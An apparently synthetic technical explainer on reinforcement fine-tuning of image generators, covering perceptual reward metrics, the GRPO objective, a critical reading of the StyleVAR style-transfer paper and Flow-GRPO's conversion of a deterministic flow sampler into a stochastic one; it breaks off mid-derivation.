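# Reinforcement fine-tuning of image generators with perceptual rewards, and the role of output diversity

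## Image generators, perceptual rewards and group-relative advantages

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from an input, such as a text prompt, a photograph paired with a painting whose style the photograph should take on, or a small, blurred image that needs enlarging. Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training for a generator that already works. The generator produces several images for one input, a scoring model rates each one, and the training step makes the better-rated images more likely and the worse-rated ones less likely. A perceptual reward is a score that estimates how good an image looks or how closely it resembles another image.

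Most of the work is recent. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 papers on reinforcement learning for images, video and 3D content in 2019–2020, and 91 from January 2024 through July 2025. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), also a survey, counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that apply Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method first developed for language models, to generators of images, video, speech and other media.

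Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over images given an input, called the *condition*. Each image sampled from the generator is a *candidate* or *rollout*. The candidates for the same condition in one training step form a *group* of size G.

### How generators make images, and where chance enters

A diffusion model turns noise into an image. Its developers add Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to training images step by step, and train a neural network to reverse the process. Flow matching, a close relative, has become the dominant approach in image generation, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*. The common version draws a straight line between a real image x₀ and a sample of pure noise x₁:

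$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Training blends a clean image x₀ with noise x₁ in proportions set by a time t, from pure image at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1. (Some papers number time the other way round.) The network receives the blend and the value of t, and predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from image to noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a short step against the predicted velocity, with a new prediction at each step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text-to-image model in the Flow-GRPO experiments, takes 40 steps by default.

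A diffusion sampler can draw fresh noise at every step as well as at the start. A flow model normally follows a deterministic path, so the starting noise, which is set by a random seed, determines the entire image. Flow-GRPO therefore has to add randomness to the steps before it can train a flow model.

Like a language model, an autoregressive image model generates tokens one at a time, each conditioned on those before it. A separate tokenizer produces the tokens by compressing an image into a small grid of feature vectors and replacing each vector with the index of the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A decoder can turn the resulting grid of whole numbers back into pixels. In the standard arrangement, as *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) describes it, the model treats the h by w grid as a single sequence of length N = hw, ordered row by row. For each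 position, the model outputs a probability for every codebook entry, and the sampler draws one.

Generating tokens one at a time is slow at high resolution. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), or VAR, predicts the next scale instead of the next token. The model produces a very coarse token map of the whole picture, then progressively finer ones, each conditioned on all the coarser maps. It generates all tokens within a map in parallel. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels typically takes around ten scales, according to *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025). The survey *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024) lists another variant that predicts raw pixels without a tokenizer. All of these designs sample each token or pixel at random, so an autoregressive model gives different candidates for the same input without any modification. In the next-scale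 design, a different sample in an early, coarse map also changes the finer maps conditioned on it.

### What ordinary training leaves out

Ordinary training never scores a finished picture from the generator. A flow model's loss measures the error of one velocity prediction, at one noise level, for one training image. An autoregressive model's loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true next token, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. Liang and colleagues describe such objectives as surrogates that often fit poorly with perceived quality, meaning or physical plausibility.

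The fit is poor for three reasons. First, numerical error differs from visible error. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) give the example of blur, which changes pixel values only slightly but the look of an image a great deal. A sixth finger on a hand is also a conspicuous error that occupies very few pixels. Second, autoregressive models learn to predict each token from the true preceding tokens, but in use they must continue from their own tokens, including any mistakes. Third, likelihood training doesn't distinguish better images from worse ones, so it pushes the generator towards whatever the training set contains, including dull and badly composed pictures.

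Many of the things developers care about, such as a person's choice between two pictures, have no derivative with respect to pixels, which limits what a loss written directly for visual quality can capture. Reinforcement learning needs only a number for each finished image. This flexibility is its main attraction here, but it also means that the results depend mostly on how that number is produced.

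### Four kinds of perceptual reward

**Similarity to a reference image.** Full-reference metrics compare a candidate image with a known target, such as the original version of a low-resolution photograph. LPIPS, the most widely used learned metric of this kind, comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected 484,000 human judgments. For most of these, a person looked at a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, then chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, colour shifts, compression, and the output of neural networks and of real programs for tasks such as super-resolution and deblurring.

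LPIPS passes two images through a neural network trained on another task, typically image classification, and measures the distance between the network's internal activations, using weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. These distances matched human judgments much better than older formulas such as PSNR and SSIM did. This held across different network architectures and even for some networks trained without human labels, but networks with random weights did considerably worse.

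Small patches say little about composition. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, therefore used whole images. They generated 20,000 triplets with Stable Diffusion, each a reference and two variations that might differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects, and asked people which variation was more similar to the reference. They then tuned large vision models on the answers. The resulting metric predicted the human choice in 96.16% of cases on their own dataset, and it gives particular weight to foreground objects and semantic content. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) writes the distance as

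$$D(I_1, I_2) = 1 - \frac{E(I_1)\cdot E(I_2)}{\lVert E(I_1)\rVert\,\lVert E(I_2)\rVert},$$

where E(I) is the embedding of image I, a list of numbers that summarises it. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so D is zero when they point the same way. LPIPS and DreamSim are both distances. To use either as a reward, a training run has to reverse its sign or subtract it from a constant.

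An image generated from a text prompt has no correct version to compare it with. No-reference metrics such as MUSIQ, MANIQA and DeQA estimate quality from the image alone. Their developers fitted them to human ratings of images, usually averaged into a mean opinion score. DeQA is built on a multimodal language model and computes its score from the probabilities of particular answer tokens (Hong, Kao et al., 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*). Because these metrics don't use the prompt, a sharp image of the wrong subject can score very well.

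PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward use both the prompt and the image to predict human preference. PickScore was trained on a large set of comparisons in which people chose between two images generated from the same prompt. PickScore and the second version of HPS are fine-tuned from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model of images and text. A preference score combines fidelity to the prompt, visual quality and the taste of the people who made the choices, among other things. It also has no natural unit, so scales differ between models. On the same set of prompts, images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium average 22.34 on PickScore and 0.87 on ImageReward.

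**Multimodal language models as judges.** A language model that accepts images can judge a picture by answering questions about it. VIEScore relies on such a model's general knowledge, with no extra training. UnifiedReward fine-tunes one to return a numerical score. Other methods break the prompt into questions ("is there a dog?", "is it brown?") and check the answers against the picture. Without fine-tuning, the judge's standard comes from its broad training on text and images and from the wording of the instruction, which a developer can quickly change. These categories overlap, and DeQA could also go under this heading.

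Rule-based rewards work differently: a formula checks whether the picture meets a stated requirement. For prompts that ask for a certain number of objects, Liu and colleagues in *Flow-GRPO* use

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where N_ref is the number in the prompt and N_gen the number that an object detector finds. A picture with three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For prompts that ask for written words, the reward is one minus the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text, divided by the length of the requested text, with a floor of zero.

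A rule of this kind leaves less room for dispute than a learned estimate of beauty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that its developers used rules instead of neural reward models for training on mathematics and code because they had found that the reward models could be exploited in large runs. Rules offer only part of this protection for images, because the object detector is itself a learned model and makes mistakes. The rule also ignores how a picture looks, for which there is no formula, so an ugly picture of four giraffes scores as well as an attractive one.

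### Group Relative Policy Optimization

GRPO's developers proposed it for language models in 2024 as a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). One round of GRPO on an image generator goes as follows.

1. **Sample.** For an input c, draw G candidates y₁, …, y_G from the generator in its current state. Call this frozen state π_old.
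2. **Score.** Compute a reward R_i = R(y_i, c) for each candidate.
3. **Compare.** Convert each reward into a group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

4. **Update.** Adjust the generator's parameters θ so as to increase

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid c)},$$

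averaged over many inputs. Then start again with the updated generator.

Here mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and π_θ is the generator during the update. The ratio ρ_i measures how much more or less probable candidate y_i has become since sampling. The function clip(ρ, a, b) returns ρ if it lies between a and b, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. The small number ε sets those limits, and π_ref is a reference model (a saved copy of the generator). D_KL measures the difference between two distributions, and β is the weight of that difference in the total.

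Suppose four candidates receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last image more probable and the first less probable, while the middle two contribute nothing. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL term would have any effect. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's unit, so the same settings can work for scores near 22 and scores near 1.

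A raw reward is hard to interpret because the same score, such as a PickScore of 22, may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore trains a second neural network, the value model or critic, to predict the expected reward, which serves as a baseline. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the candidates for the same input as the baseline. This saves memory, which *Flow-GRPO* gives as its reason for choosing GRPO over PPO. But sampling takes more computation, because every input requires a group of images and a diffusion or flow model needs dozens of steps to generate each one. The average of a small group is also a rough estimate of the expected reward. DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 outputs per question.

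**The clipped ratio.** Since samples take a lot of compute to generate, PPO reuses each batch for several small updates, and the ratio corrects for the batch having come from a slightly older policy. The ratio starts at 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a value above 1 means the new policy has raised the probability of the sampled action, and a value below 1 means it has lowered it. Without a limit, repeated updates on one batch can move the ratio far from 1 and ruin the policy.

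With ε = 0.2, raising a candidate's ratio above 1.2 adds nothing more to the objective if its advantage is positive, and lowering the ratio below 0.8 adds nothing more if its advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula makes this rule one-sided, so the objective still includes the full loss when an update has moved a candidate's probability in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that the untrained random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, below the untrained policy.

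Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio further, but it does not bound the ratio itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. The choice of ε also varies widely in practice. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the developers set ε to 10. The lower limit was therefore −9, which had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, and the upper limit applied only when a probability had increased elevenfold. The developers explain that a low ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens, while a high one risks instability.

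The KL penalty discourages the generator from moving far from a reference model, usually the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates this divergence from the sampled outputs as u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(y_i | c) / π_θ(y_i | c). If the trained model gives an output half the probability that the reference model gives it, u is 2 and the penalty is about 0.31 before multiplication by β. Clipping restrains movement only from the generator's state at the latest sampling, so a long series of modest updates can still carry the generator far from where it began. The penalty acts on this accumulated drift. The reference model can also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* replaces it with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps,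 and uses a small β of 0.001.

The formula above treats an image as a single action with a single probability. For an autoregressive generator, that probability is the product of the token probabilities. For diffusion and flow models, implementations usually treat each denoising step as an action with its own ratio and apply the candidate's single advantage to every step. The early steps, which determine the layout, therefore receive the same credit as the late ones, which refine detail. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat this equal credit as a weakness and review several attempts to replace it.

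### Reward hacking and diversity collapse

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. According to Hong and colleagues, this happens because the reward is an imperfect proxy for the true goal, so training finds images that score well because of flaws in the scorer but serve that goal badly.

Diversity collapse occurs when different random seeds start producing nearly the same image for the same input. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues classify it as a form of reward hacking. Each image may still look good on its own, so a metric that scores images one at a time can miss the collapse.

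## Style transfer: sixteen stylisations of one image pair

A style-transfer model takes a content image, such as a photograph of a street, and a style image, such as an ink drawing, and redraws the street in the style of the drawing. A viewer could accept many different results, from one that keeps every window frame to one that reduces the houses to a few strokes. In *StyleVAR* (2026), Jing, Zhang and colleagues give this variety as a reason to train with GRPO. They argue that a group of candidates for one image pair will differ in real ways, which makes the group-relative advantages informative, though this depends on how the reward scores those differences.

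### The generator and its supervised training

StyleVAR is a next-scale autoregressive model with about 600 million parameters, built from a pretrained VAR model. It generates each 256 by 256 pixel image as ten token maps, which range from a single token at the coarsest scale to a 16 by 16 grid at the finest and total 680 tokens. The same tokenizer converts the content and style images into maps at the same ten scales.

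The content and style tokens enter through the attention layers. Attention compares queries with keys, and the strength of each match sets how much of the corresponding value reaches the output. Image models usually take the queries from the picture being generated and the keys and values from the condition. Jing and colleagues reverse this, taking the queries from the style and content tokens and the keys and values from the picture so far. Each attention layer therefore reweights features that the picture already has. This is meant to keep every scale consistent with the coarser ones before it.

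The first stage of training is supervised and runs for ten epochs on about 268,000 triplets from two datasets, OmniStyle-150K and ImagePulse. Each triplet consists of a content image, a style image and a target stylisation. The stage uses the usual token-prediction loss, which penalises a different codebook entry at a fine scale even if the picture looks almost the same. A loss on the decoded picture would avoid this, but gradients can't pass through the sampling of discrete tokens, so the second stage uses GRPO.

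### From distances to advantages

The reward is the DreamSim distance D between the candidate x̂ and the target x, multiplied by −5:

$$R(\hat{x}, x) = -5\, D(\hat{x}, x).$$

Each training step takes 16 image pairs and samples 16 candidates for each pair, making 256 pictures in total. For every token, the sampler keeps the 900 most probable of the 4,096 codebook entries, cuts these further to keep 96% of the probability, and draws from those left. The candidates for one pair differ only because of these draws.

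For example, suppose a group has only four candidates, at distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30 from the target. The rewards are then −1.0, −1.1, −1.2 and −1.5, with a mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.187. The advantages are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training therefore favours the two closest candidates over the most distant one, and the candidate at 0.24 contributes nothing.

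Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 5. The factor matters only relative to quantities that do not scale with it, such as the small constant that the developers add to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero and the threshold for replacing the reference model, described below.

During supervised training, the developers rotate the content images, change their brightness and crop the style images at random, so that the model can't rely on superficial features. They switch these augmentations off for GRPO. If one candidate started from a rotated photograph and another from the original, the rotated one would probably lie further from the target whatever tokens the sampler drew, and the advantage would penalise those tokens for a difference in the input. Applying the same perturbation to the whole group, with a matching change to the target, would also avoid this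 problem, and might have been worth trying because the training data contain few distinct content images.

### Weighting the ten scales

A candidate has one advantage but 680 tokens, and 256 of them belong to the finest map. If every token counted equally, that map would carry 38% of the total weight and the single coarsest token about 0.15%, although the coarse maps settle the layout. StyleVAR therefore weights each token by the size of its map:

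$$w_t = \frac{1}{Z}\,(h_k w_k)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7,$$

where h_k and w_k are the height and width of the map at scale k, and Z makes the 680 weights sum to one. An exponent of 0 would treat all tokens alike, and an exponent of 1 would give every map the same total. At 0.7, the coarsest token weighs about 48 times as much as a token in the finest map (*StyleVAR* puts it at roughly 60, which its own formula doesn't support). The finest map's share of the total falls to 18%, and the three coarsest maps together rise from 2% to 15%.

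*VAR RL Done Right* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced this weighting for NextFlow, a 7-billion-parameter text-to-image model, and compared exponents on one task, rendering legible words. NextFlow spelled 55.4% of words correctly before reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, accuracy was 66.0% with an exponent of 1.2, 68.6% with 1.0, 70.5% with 0.8 and 71.4% with 0.6. The lowest exponent tested gave the highest accuracy, so the optimum may be lower still. The comparison did not include an unweighted run.

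A separate experiment by Sun and colleagues supports the emphasis on coarse maps more directly. They split generation at an intermediate scale and gave the part before the split three updates for every one after it. They scored each unfinished picture by completing it twice and combining the two rewards. After 300 steps, word accuracy was 66.8% with a split at the 128-pixel scale and 57.4% with a split at the full 1,024 pixels. StyleVAR adopts the weighting but not the intermediate reward, and uses an exponent from the middle of the range that worked for lettering. The best exponent for style transfer could well be different, because brushwork and grain depend more on the fine maps than the arrangement of letters does. Jing and colleagues report no tests of other values.

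### Replacing the reference model

The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, at first keeps StyleVAR close to the supervised model. *StyleVAR* argues that keeping this model as a fixed reference increasingly penalises improvements that training should keep, so the developers replace the reference during training. GRPO changes only a set of LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to frozen weights, with 131 million parameters in total. Switching the adapters off gives the reference model without a second copy in memory. To replace the reference, the developers merge the adapters into the frozen weights and start new ones at zero.

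DeepSeek-R1's developers replaced their reference model on a fixed schedule, while StyleVAR's rule depends on progress. StyleVAR merges only when the running average of the reward has exceeded its level at the last merge by 0.05 for 50 steps and at least 300 steps have passed. A reward increase of 0.05 corresponds to a change of 0.01 in DreamSim distance. The total improvement on unseen OmniStyle pairs was 0.0112, which suggests that few merges took place, unless the reward rose much further on the training pairs.

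Each merge weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model. Under a KL penalty of weight η, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(R/η), a standard result that Sun and colleagues also use. If training reached that optimum, took it as the new reference and reached the optimum again, the new policy would be proportional to π_ref exp(2R/η), as if the penalty had been half as strong from the start. After n such rounds the effective penalty weight is η/n, and probability concentrates increasingly on the few pictures with the highest reward. Real training stops short of these optima but moves in the same direction.

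A second rule allows an emergency merge after only 50 steps if the estimated divergence from the reference exceeds 2.0. Its stated purpose is to prevent the policy from diverging, but the merge resets the measured divergence to zero by moving the reference to the generator when the generator has drifted furthest from it.

### When variety in a group is informative

The claim about plausible stylisations can be put to a mathematical test. Let J be the expected reward for a given input. Its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters is

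$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\big].$$

The probabilities of all possible images sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the expected value of ∇ log π_θ is zero. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this Bartlett's first identity. It follows that subtracting the expected reward inside the brackets changes nothing:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R])\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \operatorname{Cov}\big(R,\ \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big).$$

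The policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability. A covariance is zero when either quantity is constant. For any single parameter, its magnitude can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the spread of the rewards limits the size of the gradient. Differences among the images contribute to the gradient only by producing differences in reward.

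Sixteen stylisations of a street could all lie at a DreamSim distance of 0.25 from the target, even with some in heavy line, some in pale wash, and some nearly abstract. A viewer would call the group very diverse, yet every advantage would be zero because the rewards are equal. DreamSim depends on the angle between two embeddings, so images whose embeddings are at the same angle from the target's earn the same reward, however far apart they are from one another.

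*TikArt* (2026), a paper on a model for fine-grained visual reasoning, notes that right-or-wrong rewards easily produce exact ties, for example when every answer in a group is wrong. A continuous distance almost never produces an exact tie, but when scores are nearly tied, dividing by the standard deviation scales up even trivial differences until they count as much as large ones. The section on Pref-GRPO discusses this problem.

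Low reward variance also slows learning, even when the reward is accurate. In experiments on language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of the reward under the initial policy correlated with later improvement, with coefficients between 0.71 and 1.00 depending on the measure. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did.

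StyleVAR's argument therefore depends on DreamSim responding to the ways stylisations differ, and there is some evidence that it does. The thesis behind the metric, *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, finds it sensitive to colour and layout. For texture, *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from original textures with 10,000 pairs containing one original crop and one synthetic imitation. A good metric should assign a smaller distance to two originals than to an original and an imitation. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS and DISTS, another learned metric.

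The direct check would be to measure the spread of rewards within each group during training, but Jing and colleagues plot only the average reward. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tracks the within-group standard deviation of each scoring criterion in virtual try-on, where a model dresses a photographed person in a given garment. The source integrity criterion had the smallest spread in all three training periods examined, and so had the least influence on the update. A similar breakdown for StyleVAR could show whether its advantages come mostly from differences in style or from candidates that damaged the content.

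The group average that GRPO subtracts includes each candidate's own reward, which slightly shrinks the gradient. Without division by the standard deviation, candidate i contributes (R_i − R̄)∇ log π_θ(y_i). The other candidates' rewards are independent of y_i, so their share of R̄ averages out to zero. The candidate's own share, R_i/G, removes one G-th of the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i - \bar{R})\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i)\big] = \nabla J - \frac{1}{G}\nabla J = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla J.$$

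For StyleVAR's groups of 16 the factor is 15/16, a reduction of about 6%, and for the group of four above it is 3/4. The direction stays the same. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), on training language models to write GPU code, derives the same factor and shows that comparing each candidate with the average of the others removes it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the learning rate absorbs a constant factor, so the two versions are equivalent in practice. That holds for StyleVAR, where every group has the same size. The factor is no longer exact once the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, which is random and depends on R_i.

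### One target for a task with many answers

The main objection to StyleVAR's reward is that it measures closeness to one stylisation, although the developers themselves observe that many are plausible. If the target renders the street in fine lines, a candidate in broad strokes scores badly even if a viewer would accept it as the same drawing style. In the worked example, the candidate at 0.30 may have lost the shape of the houses, or it may be a good picture drawn more boldly, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

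The origin of the targets adds to this doubt. In *OmniStyle*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated about 2,000 content images with a text-to-image model, paired each with 100 style images, and stylised every pair with six existing style-transfer models. The filtered dataset keeps only the highest-scoring of the six results, using a score that weights style consistency at 0.6 and content preservation and aesthetic appeal at 0.2 each. StyleVAR's ground truth for an OmniStyle pair is therefore one of six model outputs, and different weights could have selected another. A candidate loses reward for differing from this target, even if it closely resembles the second-highest-scoring output or improves on the target.

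In *PortraitRL*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to supervised training for portrait pose transfer, in which a model changes a person's pose but keeps their face and clothing. They argue that one instruction allows several valid layouts, so training on a single target penalises reasonable alternatives too heavily. StyleVAR's second stage measures error by perceived similarity instead of by tokens, so it does not penalise differences people cannot see, but it still uses a single target.

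One advantage of a target is that the highest possible reward goes to a picture that looks like a competent stylisation, so a generator can't raise its score indefinitely by exaggerating a feature the scorer favours. A reward that accepts several answers needs another way to prevent this.

One way is to keep targets but use more of them, and to reward the distance to the nearest:

$$R(\hat{x}) = -5\,\min_k D(\hat{x}, x_k).$$

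Using the distance to the nearest target matters here because averaging the distances can favour a blend of styles. Suppose a pair has an ink target and a watercolour target. A good ink version lies at 0.05 from the first and 0.45 from the second, while a muddy blend lies at 0.22 from each. The average distance is 0.25 for the ink version and 0.22 for the blend, so the blend would score better. The nearest-target rule gives 0.05 and 0.22, which favours the ink version. For OmniStyle, the full dataset of a million triplets already contains the additional targets, as it includes the outputs of all six models. Someone would still have to decide which of them are acceptable, because the existing formula only ranks them.

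The alternative is to score the candidate against both inputs, on how well it keeps the content of the photograph and adopts the style of the painting. Both scores are needed, because either alone would favour returning one of the inputs, the painting for style or the photograph for content. They must also carry comparable weight. Wu and colleagues use a multimodal language model to score the preservation of details and the following of instructions separately, then standardise each score within the group before adding them. They warn that with a plain sum, training may improve the easier criterion and neglect the harder one.

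General-purpose scorers recognise style poorly. *StyleDoctor* (2026) tested scorers on pairs of images in which one image's style had been deliberately weakened and people had confirmed the difference. CLIP scored the better-styled image higher in 36.6% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. CSD, a model for comparing styles, reached 55.4%, and StyleDoctor's own reward model reached 75.3%. According to the paper's abstract, that model's training set has 400,000 image pairs in 1,000 style categories.

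The choice of reward model affects how well the trained generator performs. *Style-GRPO* (2026) starts several GRPO runs from one supervised model and changes only the reward. On an image-editing benchmark, GPT-4o rated the supervised model 4.50 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it 4.34. Training with ImageReward raised the GPT-4o rating to 4.55 but lowered the Gemini rating to 3.97. Training with a reward model built for style transfer raised both, to 4.74 and 4.46. That reward model's own training data included mismatched content and style images as well as failed stylisations, to give it examples of both kinds of error.

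These rewards accept several answers but do not require variety, so a generator that always returned the same acceptable picture would get the maximum score from any of them. Super-resolution raises a related difficulty, since several sharp images can be acceptable restorations of one blurred input.

### Results before and after GRPO

Jing and colleagues compare the supervised model with the GRPO model on unseen OmniStyle pairs, on ImagePulse, and on randomly paired MS-COCO photographs and WikiArt paintings. Style loss compares texture statistics, and content loss compares features of the depicted scene.

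| Measure | OmniStyle | ImagePulse | COCO + WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim distance (lower is better) | 0.2276 → 0.2164 | 0.3168 → 0.2979 | 0.6986 → 0.6793 |
| CLIP similarity (higher) | 0.8704 → 0.8740 | 0.7903 → 0.8000 | 0.5308 → 0.5335 |
| LPIPS (lower) | 0.4743 → 0.4656 | 0.5618 → 0.5572 | 0.7398 → 0.7286 |
| SSIM (higher) | 0.3975 → 0.4024 | 0.4282 → 0.4320 | 0.2713 → 0.2677 |
| Style loss (lower) | 0.0468 → 0.0466 | 0.0452 → 0.0387 | 0.0206 → 0.0199 |
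| Content loss (lower) | 116.4 → 114.6 | 180.8 → 182.1 | 160.1 → 157.5 |

Sixteen of the eighteen figures improved. The exceptions were content loss, which rose by 0.7% on ImagePulse, and SSIM, which fell by 1.3% on the COCO and WikiArt pairs. Most of the gains are small, and there are no error bars. On OmniStyle, DreamSim distance fell by 5%, more than any other measure changed, as expected since training optimised it.

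*StyleVAR* identifies DreamSim and CLIP similarity as the clearest gains, but these are hardly separate evidence. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for illustrated stories, average DreamSim distance and CLIP similarity had a correlation of −0.98 across 32 system configurations. The 14% fall in style loss on ImagePulse is better evidence because style loss was not part of the reward, though it barely changed on OmniStyle.

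The only outside baseline is AdaIN, a fast method from 2017 that matches the mean and variance of network features between two images. On OmniStyle, AdaIN's DreamSim distance is 0.6522. Supervised training accounts for about 97% of StyleVAR's lead over AdaIN on this measure, and GRPO accounts for the rest. The comparison leaves out the newer models that produced the OmniStyle targets and the model that Wang and colleagues trained on those targets.

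Jing and colleagues also did not ask people which results they preferred. In the *StyleDoctor* study, 50 participants each made 20 comparisons per task. For transfer from a reference image, they chose the reinforcement-trained version of OmniStyle over the original 71% of the time, but they judged only the match in style, not how well the content was preserved. StyleVAR also reports no measure of diversity, although one was readily available. Comparing the average DreamSim distance among the 120 possible pairs in a group of 16 before and after GRPO would show whether the variety that motivated the method survived training.

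Jing and colleagues report that the model does worse on pictures collected from the internet and on human faces. They attribute the first weakness to the OmniStyle data, whose roughly 150,000 triplets use only about 1,800 distinct content images, which the model has probably partly memorised. GRPO training used the same triplets, so it could not add new content images.

The COCO and WikiArt pairs should be the hardest test of such memorisation, but their scores are difficult to interpret. DreamSim, LPIPS and SSIM all need a reference image, but random pairs have no target, and neither the paper nor the model card specifies one. If the reference was the photograph or the painting, a model could get a perfect score by returning that image unchanged. With the photograph as reference, a lower distance might also just mean weaker stylisation. If the reference was another style-transfer model's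 output, the single-target problem would return. Style loss and content loss in their usual form need only the two input images, so their declines of 3.4% and 1.6% are more usable evidence on these pairs.

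## Flow-GRPO: making a deterministic generator produce different candidates

StyleVAR samples every token at random, so its candidates differ without any change to the sampler. A flow model samples only its starting noise at random, then follows a fixed path to the image. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues add fresh noise along that path during training without changing the overall distribution of images.

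### Why GRPO cannot use a fixed path

Liu and colleagues treat denoising as a sequence of decisions, following DDPO, an earlier method for diffusion models. At each step, the state is the prompt, the time t and the partly denoised image x_t. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the probability of moving to that image from x_t. The reward model scores only the finished image. GRPO needs the step probabilities to compute its ratio.

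A deterministic sampler can move from x_t to only one next image. After an update, the new velocity generally leads to a slightly different image, so the new generator has no chance of repeating the old step. The ratio is then zero and stays zero under small parameter changes, so it provides no gradient for training.

The finished image has a probability density because the starting noise is random. Calculating it means tracking how the flow stretches and compresses the space around each path, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026), much of the work on training flow models with freshly generated samples consists of finding tractable substitutes for this calculation.

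A deterministic generator still produces different pictures, with different rewards, from different seeds. But the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability, and a deterministic step has no usable log-probability. GRPO can therefore rank the pictures, but it cannot raise or lower the probability of the steps that produced them.

### Adding noise without changing the distribution

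The path of a flow model follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v dt, in which the velocity v fixes each movement. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds a random term. Flow-GRPO replaces the first with

$$dx_t = v_t\,dt - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,s_t\,dt + \sigma_t\,dw,$$

where dw is random Gaussian movement and σ_t sets its strength. Generation runs from t = 1 to t = 0, so dt is negative. The term s_t, called the score, is the gradient of log p_t, where p_t is the distribution of partly denoised images at time t. It points towards images that are more probable at that noise level.

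Random movement alone would spread the images out too widely, so the score term pulls them back towards probable regions by just enough to compensate. Liu and colleagues derive this term from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under steady and random movement. Individual paths vary from run to run, but the distribution over many runs at each time t, called the marginal distribution, is the same as under the ODE.

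The conversion needs no new network, because the velocity determines the score:

$$s_t = -\frac{x_t + (1-t)\,v_t}{t}.$$

The numerator has a simple meaning. Since x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ and v = x₁ − x₀, the sum x_t + (1 − t)v equals x₁, so it is the model's estimate of the noise in the current image. Writing this estimate as x̂₁, a step of length δ becomes

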